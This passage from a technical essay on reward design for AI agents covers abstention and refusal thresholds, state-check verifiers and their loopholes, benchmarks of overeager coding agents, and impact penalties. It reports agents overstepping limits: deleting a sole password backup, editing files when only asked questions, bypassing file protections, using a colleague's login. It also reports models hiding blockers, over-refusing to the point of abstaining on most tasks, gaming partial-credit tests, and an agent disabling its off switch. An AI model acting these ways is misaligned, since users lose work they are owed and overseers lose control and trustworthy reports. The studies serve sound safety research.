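| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and right ones by only 1.1. Raising it further to 0.5 cut wrong answers by 3.6 points and right ones by 6.1. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is best, but they score the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which gives the outcomes the same weights as training with a reward of 0. For a user who considers a mistake three times as bad as a right answer is good, the model trained with 0.5 would be the best of the three.

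Training a model on examples of abstention can make it abstain far too often. Wei and colleagues also trained a model on examples that answered "I don't know" to every question it had failed 256 times. The model then abstained on 91.3% of grade-school mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The model trained with the three-level reward abstained on 2.7% of the problems and got 84.6% right.

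### Why the abstention reward is hard to tune

The threshold formula describes how a perfect reward maximizer would behave, but trained models can behave quite differently. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same model repeatedly with abstention rewards from −1 to 0. At −1, where abstaining is penalized as much as a mistake, the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9, the threshold is only 5%, but the share of questions the model answered dropped sharply. Raising the reward further changed little. In a larger comparison with rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the share answered varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings.

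Dividing by the standard deviation probably explains much of this, as it does with small length penalties. If a group of five contains four wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention has an advantage of +2 whether it earns −0.9 or 0, but 0 if it earns −1. On questions the model always gets wrong, a reward of −0.9 therefore encourages abstention as strongly as a reward of 0. The exact value matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The 18-point range in the CRAG experiment may mean that such groups were more common there.

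*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same division can also cancel a penalty for mistakes. If seven outputs in a group of eight abstain and one answers, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, regardless of the size of the penalty. A penalty of 9 is meant to make the model answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 90%. But once the model rarely answers, training encourages it to answer whenever that chance exceeds 50%.

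Che and colleagues also explain how a penalty can make a model stop answering questions it can answer. The push to change P, the current chance that the model answers, is proportional to P × (1 − P). This factor is 0.25 when P is one half and about 0.001 when P is 0.001, so a model that has nearly stopped answering gets almost no push to start again. Trainers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but they prove that the effect of this second penalty shrinks by the same factor.

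This kind of collapse can happen only if answering every question loses reward on average. With a penalty of 9, this happens when the model's accuracy across the questions is below 90%. The decision to answer must also depend on parts of the model that different questions share, so that training the model to stay silent on hard questions also affects easy ones.

To test this, Che and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of easy and hard questions, without dividing by the standard deviation. On 500 easy questions, the median chance of answering fell from nearly 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median chance of answering the easy ones stayed at 100%. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter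 model, the chance of answering fell just as quickly and stayed near zero for about 6,000 steps before the model began answering again.

These experiments show that the mechanism is real, but they don't show how common it is, because the researchers chose the mixture to meet the conditions for collapse. They also had the model choose between answering and refusing in its first token, which is simpler than an ordinary written refusal. Something similar may still have happened to Composer. With the threshold alone, Composer should have kept making the edits it was confident in, but editing would have kept falling if the habit of asking spread from hard tasks to easy ones.

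*TIAR* (2026) is one of two proposed methods that adjust the abstention reward during training. It criticises the three-level reward for fixing the threshold for answering at a 50% chance of success on every question. Its reward for abstaining is 1 when all attempts to answer fail and falls to 0 when half of them succeed. An attempt with a 50% chance of success also has an expected reward of 0, so the threshold is still 50%, and the change only strengthens the incentive to abstain on harder questions.

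*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) studies agents that search for information. Its abstention reward starts at the estimated chance of failure, then is lowered when the agent refuses more often than a target rate and raised when it refuses less often. The target rate is 1 minus the average chance of success. This makes sense if the agent's chance of success on each question is close to either 0 or 1. But if the chance is 60% on every question, and the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the agent should answer every question, even though the target refusal rate is 40%.

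### Deciding after the model has answered

A trainer can avoid the collapse by making the model answer every question and deciding afterwards which answers to show. Che and colleagues have the model report its confidence r along with its answer and use the reward

reward = α × correct + 1 − (correct − r)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. The squared term rewards honest confidence, because a model that is right 30% of the time does best by reporting 0.3. At deployment, the software hides answers whose confidence is below the threshold.

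The weight α has to be greater than 1. With α at 0, a model that is right 30% of the time and honestly reports 30% confidence earns 0.79 on average, but a model that answers wrongly on purpose and reports zero confidence earns 1. With α at 2, the honest attempt earns 1.39 on average, while the deliberate mistake still earns 1. In the experiments with α at 2, the share of answers that the 1.5-billion-parameter model showed rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

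Zhang and colleagues separate answering from deciding when to abstain. They train the model for accuracy alone, then fit a small classifier to its internal activations to predict whether each answer is right. They compared this with abstention training on three models and three sets of factual questions, with both methods answering the same share of questions. Their method's error rate was 1.5 points lower on average than that of models trained with the three-level reward, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The average advantage came entirely from one reasoning model. On the other two models, their method's error rate was 0.3 points higher.

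They also found that the three-level reward hardly improves a model's judgment of when to abstain. When a good confidence estimate from the untrained model was used to withhold answers, 84.6% of the withheld answers would have been wrong, compared with 84.3% when the trained model abstained on its own. The trained models did better mostly because they had learned to answer more questions correctly. A separate confidence threshold lets the operator change how cautious the system is without retraining it. But the threshold only controls whether a finished answer is shown, so an agent that can delete files would need the check before it acts.

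### Refusing requests that might be harmful

Refusals need another term, because refusing a harmless request also has a cost. Let p be the chance that a request is harmless. Suppose that helping earns b if it is harmless and costs c if it is harmful, while refusing costs r if it is harmless and nothing if it is harmful. Helping then has the higher expected reward when

p > c ÷ (b + c + r)

If a reward only penalizes unsafe help, the model gains nothing by helping and loses nothing by refusing, so it should refuse any request that might be harmful. Suppose instead that safe help earns 1 point and unsafe help loses 9. The model should then help only when it is more than 90% sure the request is safe. If each needless refusal also loses 5 points, that threshold falls to 60%.

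A partial answer can be better than either a full answer or a refusal. Suppose someone asks about a dangerous mixture of household chemicals, and there is an 80% chance that the purpose is harmless. With b at 1 and c at 9, full instructions have an expected reward of −1. General safety advice might earn 0.6 if the purpose is harmless and lose 0.5 if it is not. Its expected reward is then 0.38, which is better than refusing. A grader that records only whether the model refused can't encourage this kind of answer.

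The mixture of training prompts matters as much as the penalties. Suppose the word "kill" appears in 90% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones. If half the training prompts are harmful, a prompt containing "kill" has only about a 5% chance of being harmless. If one in a thousand real requests is harmful, that chance is about 98%. A model that learned from the training mixture would refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, even though a 98% chance of being harmless would meet a 90% threshold for helping. Training on enough harmless prompts that sound dangerous can correct this.

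### When caution is worth its price

Some questions and refusals look needless only because the harm they prevent rarely appears in training. Many defensive checks in code look needless for this reason, and so does asking before an action that usually turns out fine. Suppose an agent is about to delete some files, and one time in a thousand they are the wrong ones. Completing the task earns 1, deleting the wrong files subtracts 1,000, and asking first subtracts 0.5 but always prevents the mistake. The agent earns 0.5 if it asks and 0 on average if it doesn't, so it should ask.

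Ordinary group-relative training would instead teach the model to skip the question. If half of the eight attempts in each group ask, more than 99% of groups contain no mistake, and in those groups the attempts that ask get an advantage of −1 while the others get +1. In the rare group with a mistake, dividing by the standard deviation reduces the loss of 1,000 to an advantage of −2.65, which is far too small to outweigh the hundreds of groups in which skipping the question scored higher.

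Removing the division restores the correct average, but the agent might train for a long time without seeing a mistake. The trainer could then make the mistake more frequent and reduce its penalty in proportion, for example to a penalty of 10 on one deletion in ten. The expected loss stays the same, and the agent sees the mistake often enough to learn from it. As with security checks in code, this requires someone to identify the danger first.

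## Checks for changes nobody asked for

A trainer can't list every harmful thing an agent might do, but can often list what the agent is allowed to change. A verifier can then compare the data before and after a run and fail the run if anything else changed, even if nobody predicted that particular mistake.

Programmers have long divided such a check into a postcondition, which is what must be true at the end (for example, that a refund exists), and a frame condition, which is that everything else stays as it was. A verifier that tests only the postcondition misses side effects, which are changes the task did not call for. Many side effects come from overeagerness, in which an agent pursues the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised.

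### A refund and a new address

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to refund a $40 kettle and mentions that she is staying with her sister at 9 Hill Road. The agent issues the refund and also changes the delivery address on her account.

| Record | Before | Permitted final state | Agent's final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | Delivered | Refunded | Refunded |
| Refund | None | $40 | $40 |
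| Delivery address | 4 Mill Lane | 4 Mill Lane | 9 Hill Road |

A goal-only check covers the first two rows and passes the run. A state check covers all three and fails it.

If all eight attempts in a group issue the refund and two also edit the address, the goal-only check gives every attempt the same reward, so each has an advantage of 0. With the state check, the six clean attempts have an advantage of +0.58 and the other two have −1.73, so training discourages the edit.

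The state check also changes how sure the agent must be before an edit is worth making. Let p be the chance that the customer wants the new address saved. Under the goal-only check, saving it never lowers the reward, so the agent has no reason to hold back, however small p is. Under the state check, saving it passes with probability p and leaving it alone passes with probability 1 − p, so the agent should save it only if p is above one half. The threshold is one half because an exact comparison penalizes an unwanted change and a missing one equally. That is low for a change like closing an account, where the customer would want the agent to be nearly certain.

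### Exact match in τ-bench

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built their reward on this comparison. Their benchmark tests customer-service agents for an online shop and an airline, with a language model in the role of the customer. The reward is

reward = database match × required information

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every fact the customer needs, and 0 otherwise. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but the shop's rules allow either the return or the exchange, not both. The agent passes if the return is its only change to the database and its messages contain two particular amounts of money. Extra record lookups and padded replies don't lower the reward, so the reward discourages only needless changes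 to the data.

Exact comparison works only if each task has a single correct outcome. If the customer's instructions don't specify a payment method, two good runs can end in different states. Yao and colleagues therefore ran an agent on each draft task, looked for ambiguities and rewrote the instructions, repeating this until they found none. They ran each of the 115 shop tasks more than 40 times. They also point out that a passing run can still break the rules, for example if the agent makes the return without first asking the customer to confirm.

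These checks can also pass an agent that does nothing. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) cites an earlier audit in which τ-bench scored empty responses as successful on some tasks. This probably happens when the rules forbid the customer's request, because the correct final database is then the same as the starting one.

Researchers still use τ-bench widely. *MUA-RL* (2025), which presents a method for training agents that talk to users, evaluates its models on it. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), τ-bench can also score individual actions, but most of its tasks leave those scores out of the main reward.

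### AppWorld's tests for collateral damage

In AppWorld, which Trivedi and colleagues released in 2024, an agent writes Python code to operate simulated apps for things such as shopping, music, payments and email. *ProST* (2025) gives the size of the benchmark as 750 tasks in 250 scenarios. Each task has hand-written tests of the final database. Some check for the requested result, and others check for collateral damage, for example by listing which tables may change or requiring that existing records stay intact. The tests can accept several correct outcomes, but whoever writes them has to include enough to exclude the wrong ones.

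Researchers now often train agents on AppWorld. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to raise a 14-billion-parameter model's success rate by more than 50 percentage points, with a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. During training, *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead rewards the fraction of tests passed. It requires every test to pass only in the final evaluation.

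The fractional reward can encourage collateral damage. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete one of three notes with similar titles, and the task has ten tests. One test requires that the right note is gone, and another that the other notes are intact. If the agent deletes all three, it fails only the second test and earns 0.9. If it picks one at random, it earns 1 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong, or about 0.87 on average, so deleting everything earns more on average than guessing. Under the all-or-nothing reward, deleting all three earns 0 and guessing earns 0.33 on average. An agent that can identify the right note does best under either reward, so the problem is greatest early in training, when the agent is still bad at identifying it.

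### Duplicates that the tests accept

AppWorld's tests also have gaps. In one task, the user asks the agent to request money from each coworker who hasn't paid for a shared dinner. The correct run sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, so one coworker received two, and the tests still passed. The tests match new requests to expected ones by recipient but never count them.

Abrich made the same kind of edit in 48 AppWorld tasks, which come from 16 templates. In 11 templates, repeating the last action didn't change the data again. In the other five, the tests rejected the duplicate in three and accepted it in two, the dinner task and one about a music queue. An added test that counted new records rejected all six of those duplicates and still accepted all six correct runs. By contrast, AppWorld's original tests rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work. Abrich designed the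 edits after reading the tests, so these counts show particular gaps but can't be used to estimate how common such gaps are.

Three published training methods use a set of tasks that includes the dinner task, and all three would give the duplicate the full reward. Abrich argues that such a reward wouldn't push a model towards duplicates, because it is the same with or without them. That is true if the agent knows that its first request went through. If it isn't sure, sending a second request raises the chance that at least one exists, and so raises the expected reward. With the extra test, the agent would do better to check first.

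Agents sometimes repeat requests. Among 249 older AppWorld runs that created a payment request, 29 repeated an identical call, and six of those left two identical requests in the database. None of the 29 passed, so none was wrongly counted as a success. Nobody has yet trained one model on the flawed tests and another on the repaired ones to compare how many duplicates they produce.

WorkArena, a set of browser tasks in business software, has a different flaw. A script in the web page sets a flag if the agent fills in a field that the task doesn't mention, and the verifier fails the run if the flag is set. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When Abrich ran the verifier once after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which the agent had filled in an extra field. When the verifier ran after every entry, it caught extra drop-down choices but still passed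 all eight runs in which the agent filled in an extra text or reference field last. Storing the flag outside the page fixed the problem in all 12 fields tested.

A designer can also list forbidden changes instead of permitted ones. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes ToolSandbox, another benchmark for agents, as scoring milestones and forbidden events. Abrich cites a study in which researchers made 110 harmful alterations to correct final states in three benchmarks. The official checks caught 100, and the ten they missed were all collateral changes in ToolSandbox. A list of forbidden events probably misses such changes because it covers only the damage its author thought of.

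### Limiting which edits count

A fault in a code repository can have several sound fixes, so requiring an exact match would reject most good repairs. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses three checks across 105 tasks, in which an agent repairs web pages, games, mobile apps and server software while watching the program run. A patch passes only if it repairs the fault, preserves specified existing behaviour and keeps to the changes that the task permits. The verifier applies the permitted edits to a clean copy of the project, rebuilds it and runs the tests, so leftover files and altered settings in the agent's workspace can't help a patch pass.

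The third check fails any run that makes a forbidden edit, so training discourages such edits. If the verifier only discarded the edit, an agent that rewrote an unrelated file would get the same reward as one that left it alone. The check doesn't limit how much the agent changes inside a permitted file, so an oversized patch can still pass.

Wang and colleagues have so far used the benchmark only to teach a model to copy verified repairs. The model's successes rose from one to three on nine held-out web tasks, which is too small a sample to conclude much. The researchers plan to use the verifier as a reward in later work, but how that would affect the model's side effects is still unknown.

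### How often agents overstep

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) presents a benchmark of 500 harmless requests. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish, two project files and a backup with the only copy of a system's passwords. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. Three of the four products in the paper's illustration also deleted the backup. The researchers set traps in advance and count a run as overeager if the traps show that the agent changed something or read a sensitive file without permission.

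The average rate of overeagerness was 10.8% across about 7,500 runs. This rate does not describe ordinary use, because the team kept a scenario only if a scripted aggressive agent set off more traps than a cautious one. It may also be somewhat too high, because when a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of the ones the rules had flagged were not overeager. The wrongly flagged runs were all in one category of scenario.

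A smaller set of 76 scenarios used two versions of each prompt, with and without a passage stating what the agent was allowed to do. The table shows how often Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, overstepped with three different models.

| Model | Permitted scope stated | Scope not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Nothing else differed between the two versions, so this is good evidence that the missing passage caused the increase, but the size of the increase is much less certain. For GLM-4.6, the difference shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points in the full benchmark, where the scenarios also varied in other ways. When the team repeated the MiniMax test without the stated scope, the rate was 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

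The result matters for training because the verifier's list of permitted changes is easy to copy into the prompt. A model trained on prompts that include this list could learn to follow a stated boundary without learning to infer one. Some training prompts should therefore leave the scope unstated, just as some tasks about bugs that are already fixed should leave out the permission to stop.

The software around the model made an even larger difference. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source agent that asks before continuing. Restraint did not obviously make the agent less useful, since OpenHands completed 74.8% of its tasks and Claude Code 69.9%. But the comparison excludes OpenHands runs that timed out. Qu and colleagues also disabled the products' automatic permission gates for the tests, so some of the difference may disappear in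 normal use.

### When the user only asks a question

A model may behave better if it recognises an artificial test. To reduce this problem, Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, started from 100 real sessions between programmers and coding agents and cut each one off partway through. A second model then wrote the user's messages and the results of the agent's commands for up to three more exchanges. With three models and three scenarios, this made 900 audits. A judge comparing transcripts found the continuations about as realistic as the original sessions, and models voiced even a vague suspicion of being tested in only five audits.

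In one scenario, the user only asks questions, such as why some code is slow or how to deploy it, and never requests a change. Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of 100 audits, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When one user asked how feasible a change would be, DeepSeek implemented it and replied that it was fully feasible. Another user asked why Kimi K3 had handled errors in a certain way and whether that approach might create a duplicate task. The model agreed with the criticism and edited three files.

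Some of these edits were trivial. A person who checked ten of the audits did not count changes to comments or documentation, which led to three disagreements. When the results are weighted to the full set, only about 55% of the flagged audits met this stricter standard. If that share held for Kimi K3, the model made a substantive edit in about 17 of 100 audits. Lim and Neo keep the higher figures because their definition covers any edit. People could also disagree about what the user wanted, since a programmer who asks why code is slow often hopes for a fix, but the agent could offer one and wait for a reply.

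Tasks that ask only for an answer are the easiest to check, because no files should change. The verifier would compare the files before and after the run and fail the run if anything differed. It would also have to check the answer, since otherwise an empty reply would receive the full reward.

The other two scenarios concern permissions. In one, the agent needs to edit a file that the system protects against changes, and the models got around the protection in 87% to 94% of audits. Many of them treated the protection as a fault to repair, which is reasonable if nobody has explained it. When a project rule explicitly prohibited such edits, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never got around the protection, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 audits. In the other scenario, the agent's own login fails and a colleague's login details are within reach. The models used the colleague's details in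 1% to 6% of audits. That range probably understates the tendency, because in some audits the agent never found the details.

Most of the behaviour was mild. The three models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 on a 1-to-10 scale of how far the agent overstepped and how much it mattered, and about seven in ten audits scored 1. But each model was the worst of the three in a different scenario, so a model's average may not show a particular weakness.

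### What developers report

Moonshot AI reports the same tendency in its model Kimi K3. In a passage that Lim and Neo quote, the company says the model is excessively proactive and sometimes makes unexpected decisions when it meets a small problem or an unclear request. Moonshot suspects that training on long tasks is responsible. This is plausible, because an agent that stops at every obstacle rarely finishes a long task, so a reward for finishing would favour one that keeps going. But it is speculation until somebody compares the same model trained with and without such tasks.

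In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in its own tests of realistic work settings. OpenAI also tested whether models would overstep their limits when given difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

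OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the GPT-6.2 models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on what it calls "blocker deception". OpenAI has added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions.

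A reward could in principle link these two results. If training penalises an agent for working around an obstacle but doesn't reward it for reporting one, the agent loses no reward by staying silent. No published experiment tests whether this happened to GPT-6.2. A trainer could guard against it by hiding a needed file in some tasks and rewarding the agent only if it says in its reply that the file is missing.

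Users may also judge the models differently than their developer does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, calls mission creep common in GPT-6.2 Astra and connects it with the model's skill at pleasing AI graders. This is one commentator's impression, and the explanation is as untested as Moonshot's. Experiments support more immediate causes, since stating the permitted scope reduces overeagerness, and so does an explicit rule, at least for some models.

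### Where a state check fails

Someone has to list the permitted changes before training begins. Even a correct refund may alter a timestamp, an order number and a log entry, so the verifier has to ignore those fields. It will miss unwanted changes if it ignores too many fields and fail correct runs if it ignores too few. Tasks with several good outcomes need several permitted states, or separate rules like AppWorld's.

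The comparison also covers only the data that the verifier records. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes an unusually thorough version, which compares access rights and settings as well as data. Before the experiment, the researchers damaged each database on purpose to confirm that their check would detect it. They had also planned to measure whether agents revealed protected records in their output, but they did not build that part. The comparison cannot detect such a leak, because reading a record and repeating it to the wrong person does not change the database. It may also miss an email to somebody outside the simulation.

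A check of the final state misses changes that the agent makes and then reverses. If the shop's agent changes the customer's address and then changes it back, it passes, even if a parcel was sent to the wrong house in between. An agent that learned to undo its needless changes might therefore pass while still taking risks. Checking a record of every change would catch this, but it would also penalise an agent that made a mistake and corrected it.

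Finally, an exact comparison penalizes useful initiative. Suppose the customer's bank details contain an obvious typo that will make the refund fail. If the task's author overlooked the typo, an agent that corrects it gets 0, while one that submits the refund with the wrong details gets 1. Asking about the typo may be better, but the verifier rewards that only if the author planned for the question.

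Failing the whole run can also be too harsh a penalty for a small unrequested change. In one AppWorld run that Abrich examined, the agent added the right songs to a queue and then started playing them without being asked. A full state check would give that run the same reward as one that deleted the user's music library. A smaller penalty for each extra change would preserve some credit for the finished task but, like a penalty per tool call, would penalize playing a song and deleting a library equally. Impact penalties are meant to distinguish the two without a list of permitted changes.

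## Impact penalties for agents

An impact penalty reduces an agent's reward based on how far its actions move the world from a baseline. Like a state check, it is meant to prevent side effects, but it doesn't require a list of permitted changes. Most of the research dates from 2015 to 2021, before language models could reliably edit files or run commands, and mostly uses agents that move around small simulated grids.

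*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to carry a box across a room. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, and a vase stands on the shortest path, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer could penalize breaking vases, but that wouldn't stop the robot from damaging the walls or shorting out a socket. The paper gives two reasons to hope for a general penalty on side effects. Harmful side effects are similar across tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Also, people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an accidental change is more likely to be bad than good.

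Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the idea as a formula:

utility = task utility − μ × impact

Here μ sets how much impact matters compared with the task. Their baseline is a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. They measure impact by how much switching it on changes the probabilities of millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices in Shanghai. With so many, a powerful AI could hardly take over anything without affecting some of them.

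The impact measure compares probabilities because small causes can have large effects that nobody could foresee. Suppose the AI serves a voter apricots instead of biscuits, and the voter's mood then decides a close election. This counts as low impact because many other small events could also have swung the result.

### What the agent could still do

Later researchers needed a penalty they could compute, so they based it on what an agent could still do after an action. The simplest version depends on whether the agent could return to the baseline, but it reaches its maximum after any irreversible action. Once a robot had broken eggs for an omelette, the penalty would give it no further reason to avoid setting the kitchen on fire.

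Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a finer measure. The reachability of a state is 1 if the agent is already there, shrinks with the number of steps needed to get there, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. Relative reachability compares this number for every possible state and counts only the losses:

penalty = average over all states of max(0, reachability from the baseline − reachability from the current state)

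Suppose a room has ten possible states, the vase is intact in four of them, and travel time doesn't count. Breaking the vase makes those four states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.4. Moving the vase to another shelf incurs no penalty, because the agent could move it back.

This measure is still insensitive to large amounts of damage. Suppose the room has 100 vases, and each combination of intact and broken vases is one state. Breaking the first vase makes half of the states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking a second raises the penalty to 0.75. After ten it is 0.999, so smashing the other 90 would add almost nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value. Another solution would be to average over goals that each concern one vase, so that each broken vase would add 0.01 to the penalty.

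Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, and the agent learns how much reward it could still collect for each one. The reward for an action is

reward = task reward − λ × (change in attainable value ÷ attainable value after the null action)

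For each auxiliary goal, the agent compares what it could achieve after the action with what it could achieve after doing nothing for one step. It adds up the absolute differences. Dividing this sum by the total the agent could achieve after doing nothing makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards, and λ sets the penalty's strength.

For example, suppose that after the null action the agent could collect 10, 8 and 2 on three auxiliary goals. Walking through the vase lowers the second value from 8 to 3. This change of 5, divided by the total of 20, is 0.25, so with λ at 0.67 the penalty is 0.17. A step around the vase might change the three values by 0.3 in total, for a penalty of 0.01. A three-step detour would then be penalized about 0.03, much less than breaking the vase.

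The auxiliary goals don't have to be anything a person wants, and Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random. They reason that breaking expensive equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer should have specified. In one of their tests, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

### Three baselines and their faults

The choice of baseline can give the agent new reasons to misbehave.

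| Baseline | Point of comparison | Fault it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as the agent found it | Blocking changes that others make |
| Inaction | The present world if the agent had never acted | Undoing the task's own good effects |
| Stepwise inaction | The present world if the agent had skipped its last action | Ignoring harm that an earlier action set in motion |

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the first fault with a sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten it, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the dish. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent would be penalized for this, so it takes the dish off the belt.

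The second fault appears when the agent's task is to rescue a vase from a belt before it falls off and breaks. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent loses reward for as long as the vase survives. The agent earns the most reward by taking the vase off the belt, collecting the reward for the rescue, and then putting the vase back.

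Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent this. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is penalized for the rescue once and gains nothing by reversing it.

In a revised version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested these combinations in three gridworlds. In the third, the agent must push a box out of its way, and the shortest route leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner. They scaled the scores so that 1 represents the desired behaviour and 0 the fault. "Passes" means a score close to 1.

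| Penalty | Sushi | Vase on belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Return to baseline, stepwise | Passes | Passes | 0 |
| Relative reachability, starting state | 0 | Passes | Passes |
| Relative reachability, inaction | Passes | 0 | Passes |
| Relative reachability, stepwise | Passes | Passes | Passes |

An agent without any penalty did well on the first two tests, so those tests show only that a badly designed penalty can create a fault. A penalty made the agent safer only in the third test, the box. Krakovna and colleagues also chose the strength of each penalty by its score on the desired behaviour, and a designer would not have that score for an unforeseen side effect.

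Turner and colleagues ran five similar tests. An agent without a penalty failed three of them, while full AUP with the stepwise baseline passed all five. AUP stopped a pallet on its way to a person when the baseline was the starting state, and it put the rescued vase back when the baseline was inaction.

One of the tests had an off switch that would end the run unless the agent disabled it within two steps. Disabling the switch increases what the agent can achieve, so a penalty that counts only losses doesn't discourage it. AUP also counts gains, but it has to look several steps ahead to measure this one properly. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, discounted by 0.4% per step. Disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now and disabling it on the next step is worth 249, so the measured change is only 1. Turner and colleagues solved this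 by having the agent predict what would happen if it did nothing for several more steps. The switch turns the agent off in that prediction, so the penalty for disabling it becomes large. A version of AUP that couldn't make such predictions disabled the switch.

Predictions don't remove every problem with the stepwise baseline. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. From then on, the vase would break by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. AUP would even penalize closing it, because saving the vase changes what the agent can achieve.

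Krakovna and colleagues therefore went back to a baseline that starts at the beginning of the run. Their method rewards the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, but only those that would still be possible if it had done nothing. They tested it on puzzles where the agent collects coins and can get boxes stuck where it can't retrieve them. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to the start got two boxes stuck in one puzzle and three in another. With exactly computed rewards, an agent using the new method got none stuck in the first puzzle, but the calculation ran out of memory on the second. With a neural network estimating the rewards, it got an average of 0.53 boxes stuck in the first puzzle and 1.04 in the second.

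A baseline that starts at the beginning of the run can bring back the incentive to undo the task. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, distinguish between undoing a step taken along the way, such as opening a door, and undoing the purpose of the task, such as rescuing a vase. No baseline they reviewed encouraged the agent to undo such steps without also allowing it to undo the task's purpose. One proposed remedy is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, but they point out that this gives it a reason to avoid being switched off.

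### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is a test based on Conway's Game of Life. It has billions of states, compared with dozens in the early gridworlds. A living cell survives with two or three living neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life with exactly three. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red cells. Green patterns don't affect its score, but the benchmark measures how much the agent disturbs them. Some levels contain spawners, which keep producing random yellow cells.

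Wainwright and Eckersley first tried a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On still levels where the agent had to remove red cells, a penalty of 1 per cell reduced the damage to green patterns from 27% to 19% of the maximum. The agent also completed less of the task, 70% instead of 76%.

On similar levels with spawners, a penalty of 0.5 raised the disturbance to yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91. The average run grew from 131 steps to 988 because the agent kept destroying new growth to restore the board, which is the sushi fault on a larger scale. When the agent only had to find the exit, a penalty of 0.1 cut the share of levels it completed from 64.0% to 6.7% without reducing the damage to green patterns.

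Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tried AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal (*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, 2020). They trained a small network to compress the view of the board into one number and used that number as the auxiliary reward. The table compares AUP with the same training algorithm using either no penalty or a starting-state penalty.

| Task | Side effects of AUP, compared with no penalty | Task reward of AUP, compared with no penalty | Starting-state penalty, compared with AUP |
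|---|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | 28% | Higher | Similar side effects, less reward |
| Building, with spawners | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |
| Building, many green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same | Fewer side effects, less reward |

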